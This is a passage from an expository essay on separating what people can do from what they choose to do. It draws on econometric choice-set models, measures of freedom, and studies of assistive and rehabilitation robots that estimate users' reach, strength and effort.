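$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_j, y_k) = \lambda_j \lambda_k \, \mathrm{Var}(c + t)$$

The achievements show how much the sum c + t varies, but not how much of that variation comes from c and how much from t. A child with a good school and indifferent parents can look the same as one with a poor school and devoted parents. Adding a fourth or fifth achievement of the same kind doesn't separate the two. A researcher needs something that shifts c without shifting t, and the supply factors in Bolivia did this only weakly, accounting for just 6.5 percent of the variation in knowledge capability. The researchers attribute this to crude measures of achievement, but the estimates still rest mainly on what the children had achieved.

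Studying only enrolled children also leaves out part of the problem. Some of the excluded children had no school they could attend, and others may have had one but stayed away.

Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the children's true capabilities. *Estimating capabilities with structural equation models* describes a test in a simulated society, where the researchers know each person's capability set because they created it. They apply this kind of model to the simulated data to estimate the capabilities. This is a sensible way to find faults in a method, but a good result would carry over to real people only if they turned options into achievements in roughly the way the simulated people did.

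### Choices from unrecorded option sets

Economists face the same problem when they study shopping, insurance or travel. They see what people choose, but often not what was in stock, what people could get to, or what they noticed. Charles Manski gave the problem a general form in *The Structure of Random Utility Models* (1977). The probability that someone chooses option j is

$$P(j) = \sum_{C} P(C)\, P(j \mid C)$$

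The probability that a person chooses option j, P(j), is the sum over all possible choice sets C of P(C) × P(j | C), where P(C) is the probability that the person has that set and P(j | C) is the probability that they choose j from it. Data on choices reveal only P(j), not the two probabilities that produce it. Methods for teaching robots from demonstrations usually fill in those probabilities by relying on the assumption that there is a single C.

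Suppose a library has its reading room upstairs, and 20 percent of its older members use the room. Let *a* be the share of members who can get upstairs and *d* the share of those people who want to use the room. There are only two possible choice sets, with and without the reading room, so Manski's formula reduces to

$$0.20 = a \times d$$

Perhaps everyone can get upstairs and 20 percent want to, or perhaps only 25 percent can and 80 percent of them want to. Any value of *a* from 20 to 100 percent fits, and counting visitors for another year won't narrow the range. The table shows what could narrow it.

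| | Everyone can get upstairs, few want to | Few can get upstairs, most want to |
|---|---|---|
| Can get upstairs | 100% | 25% |
| Want to, among those who can | 20% | 80% |
| Use the room now | 20% | 20% |
| Use it after the library installs an elevator | 20% | 80% |
| Use it if the library offers a large prize but no elevator | 100% | 25% |

The elevator changes who can reach the room. If it changes nothing else, and the people who couldn't climb are as likely to want to read there as those who could, the share of members who use the room afterward equals *d*. Dividing 20 percent by that share gives *a*. The prize changes what people want without changing what they can do. If it is large enough, everyone who can get upstairs will go, so the share who turn up equals *a*.

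Both conditions for the elevator can fail. The elevator also saves effort for members who could already climb the stairs. Suppose everyone could get upstairs, and the elevator raises use from 20 to 35 percent because some members hadn't thought the climb worth the effort. An analyst who overlooked this would calculate that only 57 percent had been able to climb. It is hard to make getting upstairs possible for some people without making it easier for others. The problem is smaller when the obstacle is a locked door, because giving everyone a key does nothing for those who already have one.

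The other condition fails if people have stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Suppose 25 percent could climb the stairs and 80 percent of them wanted to read upstairs, but only 10 percent of everyone else still did. After the library installs the elevator, use rises from 20 percent to 27.5 percent. The same calculation then implies that 73 percent had been able to climb, nearly three times the true figure. The increase of 7.5 points measures how many people had wanted to go but couldn't, and leaves out those who couldn't and no longer wanted to.

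Using an option can also change what people want. Aguilera and colleagues allow for this in the simulation of homelessness policy they are building. They represent conversion factors as the probabilities that actions lead to certain outcomes, and wants as rewards, so the two are separate at any given moment. But someone who has a bicycle accident may care more about safety afterward, which changes the rewards. In a real town, an analyst who compared that person's cycling before and after the accident could mistake greater caution for a reduced ability to cycle.

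Researchers can sometimes learn about choice sets without knowing in advance which changes affect only availability. Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl proposed one method in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021). In standard models in which everyone compares all the options, raising plan A's price by a dollar sends as many people to plan B as raising B's price by a dollar sends to A. This symmetry can fail if some customers stay with their current plan without looking at others until a price increase prompts them to.

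Suppose A is everyone's current insurance plan and B has 20 percent of the market after people have had a chance to switch. B gains 5 percentage points when A's price rises by $10, but A gains only 2 when B's price rises by the same amount. The extra 3 points come from people who started comparing plans because A became more expensive. B attracts the same proportion of them as of earlier comparers, so the number of people comparing plans must have grown by about 3/20, or 15 percent. To find out how many were comparing plans before the increase, researchers also need a situation in which everybody does, such as a very large price increase. In a laboratory test of their method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recovered people's preferences from their choices alone.

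The method suits options that people overlook better than options they are unable to use. For example, a higher price for staying downstairs may draw a woman's attention to the stairs, but it won't help her climb them if her knees are too weak.

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) assume only that each person's choice set has some minimum size. This is a much weaker assumption, and it gives a less precise answer. If someone picks one of five insurance plans, and their choice set contained at least three, they prefer their pick to at least two others, so it must be among their three favorites. In the library, the minimum size is one, since some members may only be able to stay downstairs. The share of members who would like to use the room can be anything from 20 to 100 percent. If every member is known to have both options, the share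 is exactly 20 percent.

This approach also works however people's wants and choice sets are related, so adaptive preferences don't invalidate it. Price differences between customers can narrow the range further. When Barseghyan and colleagues applied the approach to car insurance, they found that more than three in four households must have chosen from a limited set for their choices to make sense. These households may just not have looked at every plan. In the terms used for the woman and the stairs, most of them were probably able to buy the plans they ignored.

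### Putting a value on a set of options

Even if a survey could list everything a person is able to do, we would still have to compare the old list with the new one to decide whether the person has gained or lost. This is easy if the new list contains all the old options and more, but most changes add some options and remove others.

Counting the options seems neutral, since it requires no knowledge of what the person wants. Schokkaert describes a theorem by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, who showed in 1990 that three harmless-looking rules force one to count:

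- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom.

To see why, take four different options, a, b, c and d. By the first rule, {a} and {c} are equal, so adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. Likewise {b} equals {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} equals {c, d}, whatever the options are. The same reasoning extends to larger sets.

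Sen objected that the first rule assigns equal freedom to a person who can get home only by walking and a person who can get home only by hopping on one leg, although nearly everyone would rather walk. He concluded that a measure of freedom has to take account of preferences. Anyone designing such a measure must then decide whose preferences to use, and whether to count those a person has now, might have later, or could reasonably have. The same objection applies to Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, because when every goal is either certain or out of reach, it ranks people by the number of goals they can attain.

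Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, propose a measure that uses the individual's own preferences. Each option is a point whose coordinates show how well the person would do in different areas of life. For a capability set A, let A<sup>D</sup> contain every point that is no better in any respect than some option in A. The value of the set is

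$$\Phi(A) = \int_{A^{D}} \phi(v(a))\, da$$

The function v gives how valuable each point is to the person, and φ describes how much they care about having a range of options compared with one very good option. An option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none adds nothing, so being allowed to hop home doesn't help someone who can already walk.

Fayard and colleagues compare three sets of options scored in two areas of life, with v equal to the sum of the two scores. Set A has one option, (10, 3). Set B has eight options running from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each totaling 9. Set C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5). The table gives the value of each set for three choices of φ.

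| Set | φ = √v | φ = v | φ = v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.03 | 195 | 1,540 |
| B | 83.95 | 204 | 1,302 |
| C | 83.55 | 210 | 1,475.8 |

Each set ranks first in one column. Someone who mainly wants a very good best option should prefer A, and someone who cares more about variety should prefer B. Fayard and colleagues do not give a method for finding out which φ describes a given person, and leave that to future work. The researcher also needs v, which ranks every possible option, including those the person has never tried.

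What a person wants thus still affects the measure, even if nobody needs to know it to work out what she can do. Suppose a woman's only option gives her a score of 5 for getting around her house and 5 for talking with other people. A stair lift would raise the first score to 8, and a hearing aid would raise the second to 8. With φ = v and equal weight on both scores, the set with the lift and the set with the hearing aid are each worth 260. If she gives getting around half as much weight as talking, the set with the lift is worth 180 and the set with the hearing aid 210. The measure then ranks the hearing aid higher, even if she cares less about getting around only because her knees failed years ago.

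## Trials of robots that test what a person can do

A survey can record only what people say or have already done, whereas a robot in the same room can ask someone to try something and observe what happens, much as the children did when they put a puppet's favorite treat on the tall box. Engineers have built several robots that learn about a person's abilities this way or from the results of shared tasks. Most of these robots cannot reliably tell when a person could do what the robot asks but chooses not to.

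### A robot that asks people to reach

In *Knowing When Not to Help*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed a robot arm that learns how far a person can reach. They worried mainly about robots that help too much, for instance by fetching an item the person could have picked up. They argue that a robot often has information about what a person wants to do but not about whether the person is physically able to do it.

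They describe a position of the person's arm, q, by four angles, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow. Even with only 16 settings for each angle, there would be 65,536 positions to test, so the robot has to generalize from a few. It compares the person with a large collection of artificial users, each with a different pattern of limits, z. Each pattern comes with a function f(q; z) that is positive for positions within reach and negative for positions out of reach. The chance that a person with pattern z succeeds is

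$$P(\text{success} \mid q, z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(q;z)/\gamma}}$$

At the edge of a person's reach, f is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. The number γ controls how quickly the chance falls beyond the edge.

The robot gives every pattern a weight. After each attempt, it raises the weights of the patterns that predicted the result and lowers the others. A weighted average of their predictions, p(q), is the robot's estimate of the chance that this particular person can reach q. The robot then asks the person to try the position with the most uncertain outcome, which is the one with the highest entropy:

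$$H(q) = -p(q)\log_2 p(q) - (1-p(q))\log_2(1-p(q))$$

A position with a 50 percent chance of success has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a 90 percent chance has 0.47 bits. The robot also skips positions that are too similar to ones it has already tried.

A simpler case shows why this is efficient. Suppose a woman can reach at least the lowest of eight shelves, and each shelf is equally likely to be the highest she can reach. The best request is for the fifth shelf, because she has an even chance of reaching it. Either result rules out half the possibilities, and two more requests chosen the same way identify her highest shelf.

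Liu and colleagues tested the method on measurements of people who had worn braces that limited their movement. They scored each estimate by dividing the number of positions in both the estimated range and the true one by the number in either. The score reached about 0.50 within 20 requests and about 0.65 after 100. If the two ranges are the same size, a score of 0.50 means that a third of the positions in the estimated range are out of reach, and that the estimate misses a third of the positions the person can reach. An estimate this accurate is useful for deciding where to put a plate but too rough to rely on where a mistake could injure someone.

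A description of the person's condition can improve the robot's estimate of what they can do. In a separate test, a language model turned such descriptions into a starting estimate, which scored 0.47 before any requests and 0.80 after 20 requests. A robot that started without a description scored 0.11 and 0.54 at the same points.

Ten students then made sandwiches with the robot while wearing resistance bands to imitate an impaired arm. The robot first made 20 requests to estimate each student's reach. After that, it left an ingredient where it was if the student could probably reach it, and otherwise moved it to the edge of the estimated range, so the student still had to stretch. Students rated their physical engagement at 3.6 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than when the robot put everything close to them, and they still retrieved all four ingredients.

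This is good evidence that a robot can make people feel more involved by helping less. We can learn little from it about unwillingness, because the students had agreed to take part and the experimenters encouraged them to keep trying. The experimenters recorded a failure only after three attempts.

### What a failed request can mean

In Liu and colleagues' formula, success depends only on the arm position and the person's limits, with no term for a person who ignores the request or makes a half-hearted attempt. Suppose the woman can reach the seventh shelf but waves away the first request, for the fifth. A simple robot would conclude that her limit is the fourth shelf or lower. It would ask for the third and then the fourth, see her reach both, and settle on the fourth. The robot in the study is more cautious, because it never treats one result as conclusive. But it also avoids repeating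 requests, so it may never ask her to try the fifth shelf again.

If t is the probability that a person tries and a is the probability that an attempt succeeds, then

$$P(\text{success}) = t \times a$$

The problem with the library's upstairs reading room also arises with a single person. Suppose someone reaches a high shelf on 8 of 20 requests. They may have tried all 20 times and succeeded on 40 percent of attempts, or tried 10 times and succeeded on 80 percent. Liu and colleagues' robot would estimate the chance of success at about 40 percent in both cases. If the robot used the same γ in both formulas, its formula for the amount of help would then set assistance at 60 percent of the maximum. Someone who succeeds on 80 percent of attempts should get only 20 percent.

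Repeating the request helps only if the person makes a new decision each time. Suppose a shelf is equally likely to be within or out of a person's reach, and that 95 percent of attempts succeed if it is within reach and 5 percent succeed if it is not. The table shows how confident a robot should be that the shelf is out of reach.

| How willing the person is to try | After one failure | After three failures |
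|---|---|---|
| Always tries | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Tries 60% of the time, deciding afresh at each request | 69% | 92% |
| Has a 60% chance of being willing, and stays willing or unwilling all day | 69% | 70% |

If the person decided in the morning not to try, two more failures add almost no evidence that they can't reach the shelf. A success is good evidence that they can, because someone who couldn't reach it would succeed only by luck.

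The simplest other evidence a robot could gather is whether the person made an attempt. If the person with 8 successes moved toward the shelf on only 10 of the 20 requests, they succeeded on 80 percent of their attempts. That figure would overstate their ability, though, if they tried only when feeling strong. The cameras in the sandwich study already tracked participants' bodies, so recording attempts might not require new equipment.

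The robot could also put something the person badly wants on the shelf. If that makes the person try every time, the success rate rises from 40 to 80 percent for someone who had been skipping half the requests, but stays at 40 percent for someone who was already trying every time. Repeating the request after a rest can reveal fatigue, but a rest may also relieve boredom. It is often quicker to ask why the person didn't reach for the shelf, if the person knows and is willing to say.

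### Looking for effort in the muscles

A camera can't show how hard someone is trying to move. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used electrical signals from the upper arm as further evidence. Their wearable robot helps bend the elbow. If the arm strays from the path the robot expects, the person may be trying to move somewhere else or may be too weak to follow the path. The robot should change the path in the first case and give more help in the second.

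A steady push against the robot suggests that the person wants a different path, while a mismatch between muscle activity and the turning force at the elbow suggests that the person's strength has changed. Roughly, the robot estimates strength by dividing that turning force by the muscle's activity, as a share of its maximum. If the elbow produces 4 newton-meters while the muscle is 80 percent active, the estimate is 5 newton-meters. If the muscle is only 20 percent active, the estimate is 20 newton-meters, because the person seems to be holding a lot in reserve.

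Nine healthy people reached for targets at three heights, with and without weights on the wrist. The researchers did not tell the robot which target a person was aiming for. The robot gave each possible explanation for a movement a share of the credit. The share for a changed path was 0.49 for an unweighted reach to the middle target. It rose to 0.62 for the high target and fell to 0.38 when the target stayed in the middle but the researchers added a light weight, so the robot could partly distinguish a different target from an added weight. After the participants tired their arms by lifting weights, the robot's estimates of their strength fell at every height, but the drop was not statistically significant.

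Li and colleagues did not ask anyone to hold back, so they have not shown that the robot can recognize low effort. Their idea is still promising, since someone who isn't trying should show little muscle activity. It is less reliable after a stroke, which can prevent the brain from fully activating a muscle, so activity may be low however hard the person tries.

### Earlier robots that estimated ability

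An earlier study by Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2021), examined the difference between the command a person means to give and the one a machine receives. Participants steered a simulated robot with a sip-and-puff device, which some people with severe paralysis use to drive a wheelchair. The device recognizes hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs as four separate commands.

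To measure each person's control of the device, the researchers displayed an instruction such as "Soft Puff" and recorded what the person produced. They also tested how well people remembered which breath went with which movement. Since the instruction supplied the goal, a wrong result counted as a slip. If m is the measured command and a the movement the person wanted, the robot calculates

$$P(a \mid m) \propto P(a) \sum_{i} P(m \mid i)\, P(i \mid a)$$

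Here i is the command the person meant to give. Suppose a person remembers the commands perfectly and always produces a hard puff when they mean to, but also produces one on 30 percent of attempts at a soft puff. If the situation calls for a soft puff with 80 percent probability and a hard one with 20 percent, there is only a 55 percent chance that a measured hard puff was meant to be soft. If the probability that the situation calls for a soft puff is 95 percent, that chance rises to 85 percent. The robot changes a command only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise lets it through.

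In a study with ten people, trials were significantly faster and more successful when the robot corrected suspect commands than when it gave no help. Only blocking those commands did not make trials faster. But the participants had to follow a marked path, so the robot could treat leaving it as a mistake. At home, it could mistake a deliberate turn toward the window for an unintended breath command.

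*Online Human Capability Estimation through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction* (Sun, Cohn and Leonetti, 2023) describes a robot that infers a person's abilities without special tests. In one simulation, the robot leads a person through a building and can ask them to open doors that provide shortcuts. The designers list the abilities that each of the robot's actions requires of the person. If the robot's confidence that the person has one of the abilities required for an action falls below a threshold, it stops using that action with them anywhere in the building.

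Before it meets a new person, the robot has learned the best policy, π\*, for partners with each combination of abilities, c. It then adapts by trial and error and uses its own behavior as evidence:

$$P(c \mid \text{record}) \propto P(c) \prod_{i} \pi^{*}(a_i \mid s_{i-1}, c)$$

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the robot's action and s<sub>i−1</sub> is the situation in which the robot took it. If the robot starts acting as it would with someone who can't open doors, it infers that the person it is with can't open them.

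The estimates were eventually correct in two simulated tasks and in a real game of finding objects around a building. In the simulation, a person who could open doors refused 5 percent of the time, and the robot treated these refusals as noise. That would not keep it from misjudging someone who never opens doors because they dislike taking orders from a robot. The robot would learn to take the long way round, and would then treat its own detours as evidence that the person can't open doors. Suppose the robot starts out 80 percent confident that a person can open doors, and the best policy at a certain door is to ask 90 percent of able people and 10 percent of unable ones. Although the person has done nothing new, one detour lowers the robot's confidence to 31 percent, and a second lowers it to 5 percent.

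Sun and colleagues wanted the robot to stop making requests that don't work, whatever the reason, which is sensible for a guided tour. However, a robot that used the same estimates to decide who needs automatic doors would also select people who can open doors but are unwilling to.

*Smart Help* trained a robot to help only with what a person can't manage. The robot learned with a simulated person who did kitchen chores and had limits on how high they could reach, how much they could lift, and their ability to open, close or switch things on and off. The robot earned 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but lost 30 if the person could have managed alone. Ignoring smaller rewards and penalties, helping raised the robot's expected score whenever the chance that the person was able was below two-thirds.

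The trained robot and the simulated person completed 48 percent of the test tasks. Penalizing the robot for needless help barely changed this figure, but it raised a score for how much of the robot's help was necessary from 0.46 to 0.50. When the person failed to open a microwave, for instance, the robot opened it and left the rest to them. However, the simulated person always tried, so a failed action always meant a physical limit or an obstacle in the room. The final test also excluded cases in which the person could finish the whole task alone, so the researchers did not measure whether the robot would avoid helping someone who needed no help.

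### How help can make an able person look unable

The robots in these studies estimate ability as if their help did not affect it, but people often slack when a robot helps them too much. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) describes people with partial spinal cord injuries who used 60 percent less energy when they walked in a robot that guided their legs fairly rigidly than when therapists helped them by hand. The reviewers named the idea that this reduced effort could limit recovery the "slacking hypothesis".

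In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) showed that effort can change quickly. People with an arm weakened by a stroke followed a moving dot with that arm, while a robot learned to supply whatever support was missing. On average, they held up about half of the arm's weight. When they also had to watch for symbols on the screen and click a mouse, they held up only about a quarter, and the robot made up most of the difference. When the researchers added beeps that became more frequent as the arm drifted from the dot, effort returned almost to its earlier level while people were still doing the second task.

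Each version of the task lasted two minutes, so the patients' arms can hardly have weakened and recovered in between. The patients weren't refusing, since they were busy with a task the researchers had given them. But a robot that judged ability by how much support it had to provide would have concluded that they had lost half their strength.

Reinkensmeyer holds that slacking is automatic, which would mean people can slack without deciding to. He adds that effort falls slowly when movement errors are small. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* offers a different explanation, in which too much help makes the exercise less challenging, which lowers motivation and then effort. Slacking of that kind is closer to ordinary unwillingness. The distraction experiment fits the automatic account better, because the exercise was no less challenging when people's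 effort fell.

A small calculation shows how a willing, able person can come to look unable. Many therapy robots adjust their help after each movement by a rule of the form

$$r_{i+1} = f r_i + g e_i$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the robot's help on movement i, e<sub>i</sub> is the error, g is how strongly the robot responds to errors, and f is the fraction of its help that it keeps from one movement to the next. Suppose a person who can lift their whole arm adjusts their effort by the same kind of rule and keeps 95 percent of it from one movement to the next, while the robot keeps all of its help (f = 1). The error is the share of the arm's weight that neither the person nor the robot is supporting, and each of them adds a fifth of that error to their next effort.

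At the start, the person holds up the whole arm and the robot does nothing. The person's effort then drops slightly, the arm sags, and the person and the robot both respond. But the robot never reduces its share of the weight. After 50 movements, the person supports 29 percent of the arm's weight, and after 100 movements only 9 percent, while the robot supports 90 percent. The process can settle only with the robot doing everything. A therapist who saw only the last few movements would think the arm was nearly useless.

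If the robot instead keeps only 80 percent of its help each time, the person ends up supporting two-thirds of the weight and the robot one-sixth. The remaining sixth goes unsupported, so the arm always hangs a little low. Engineers have to accept some error to keep the person working. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer also review other remedies, such as ignoring small errors or helping only after the person has started to move. A person can get around the second by doing just enough to trigger the robot and then letting it carry the arm.

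Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking*, try to make the loss of effort visible. They point out that when a robot adjusts its help to the size of the error, the arm keeps moving accurately, which hides the person's reduced effort. Their controller therefore represents the person's contribution separately from the robot's. When the researchers artificially cut the person's push to 45 percent, the controller's measure of participation was 0.28, compared with 0.54 and 0.60 for two standard controllers. The controller can detect that a person is contributing less, but not why, and nobody in this test had slacked on their own.

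People don't always slack when a robot helps them. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, a robot based its help on how smoothly two patients moved, and it did not have to increase that help over five trials. Two patients are too few to show that this kind of help prevents slacking, but the result is a reminder that how much people slack depends on the person and the robot.

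Robots that fetch and carry can create the same feedback in larger steps. In a demonstration with the same ten students, Liu and colleagues tightened the resistance bands partway through to imitate fatigue. When a student failed to grasp a cube, the robot made new requests and then moved the cube to the nearest position it estimated the student could reach. This helps if the arm has weakened. But if the person was only distracted, picking up the closer cube doesn't show whether they could have reached the old position. A few careless moments can permanently shrink the robot's estimate of the person's reach unless it sometimes puts things farther away again. Over months, the person might also stop trying to reach that far, much as some stroke patients stop using an arm that has partly recovered.

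### What testing asks of the person

To correct such mistakes, a robot has to keep testing, which burdens the person. The most informative requests are those the person has about an even chance of failing. Twenty of them would mean about ten failures, at the edge of what the person's joints and muscles can do. These attempts are tiring, and fatigue changes the ability the robot is trying to measure. Repeated failure can also be discouraging. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer quote a stroke patient who asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

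Whether a test is worth this burden depends partly on how willing the person is. Suppose 100 women never go upstairs, though half of them could. A helper who treats them all alike will be wrong about 50 of them. If the helper asks each woman to come up and look at a leak, 70 percent of those who can climb agree, and the helper assumes the rest can't, it will be wrong about only 15. If just 10 percent of the able women agree, the helper will still be wrong about 45, so asking all 100 women will have prevented only five mistakes. Some of the women who can't climb may also try to and fall.

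A robot can avoid some of this by using tests that people have already taken. *GRACE* (2025) describes a method that predicts how far a new user can move their arms from an occupational therapist's assessment scores. The user still has to try during the assessment, but a therapist is better placed than a robot to notice when they don't. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a household robot that uses an AI model to rate 15 aspects of a user's physical and cognitive ability as high, medium or low from an image of them. This requires no effort from the user, but a photograph may show a walking frame without showing whether its owner can manage six steps. Such ratings are a reasonable starting estimate, as long as the robot drops them when the person does better.

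### Asking first and helping least

A robot can also learn what is stopping a person from doing a task if it offers the least help first, rather than doing the task for them immediately. Suppose the woman at the foot of the stairs says she wants a book from her bedroom. The robot could wait to see whether she goes, then remind her where the book is, then offer a steadying arm, and fetch the book only if she still can't or won't go. If the reminder is enough, her memory was the problem. If she goes up only once she has an arm to hold, she may lack balance or confidence.

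Zhu and colleagues outline an assistant that estimates how quickly a simulated person forgets, then chooses how much help to give. It can give a hint to someone with mild memory loss and tell someone with severe memory loss which way to go. They have not tried the assistant with real people.

There is some evidence that people like limited help. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) reports on 20 people who worked alongside a robot. When the help came from another person, 14 preferred to ask for it and six preferred the helper to step in. Seven preferred hints over complete help, and five said they would like the robot to point to the piece they needed instead of bringing it. But many participants found asking difficult, and they were more interested in having a robot offer help unprompted than in having a person do so. A robot that waits for a request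 may therefore treat someone who is too embarrassed to ask as someone who doesn't need help.

Starting with the least help is a bad rule when a failed attempt is dangerous. A robot shouldn't wait for someone to lose their balance before offering an arm. The rule can also wear people out, since someone whose knees have failed for good would have to turn down a reminder and an arm every time they wanted a book from upstairs. The robot could start with the help the person needed last time, and occasionally offer less in case they have improved. It should also ask whether the person wants the book at all. If they don't, they will ignore the reminder and the arm, and the robot will bring them an unwanted book and record that they can't climb the stairs.
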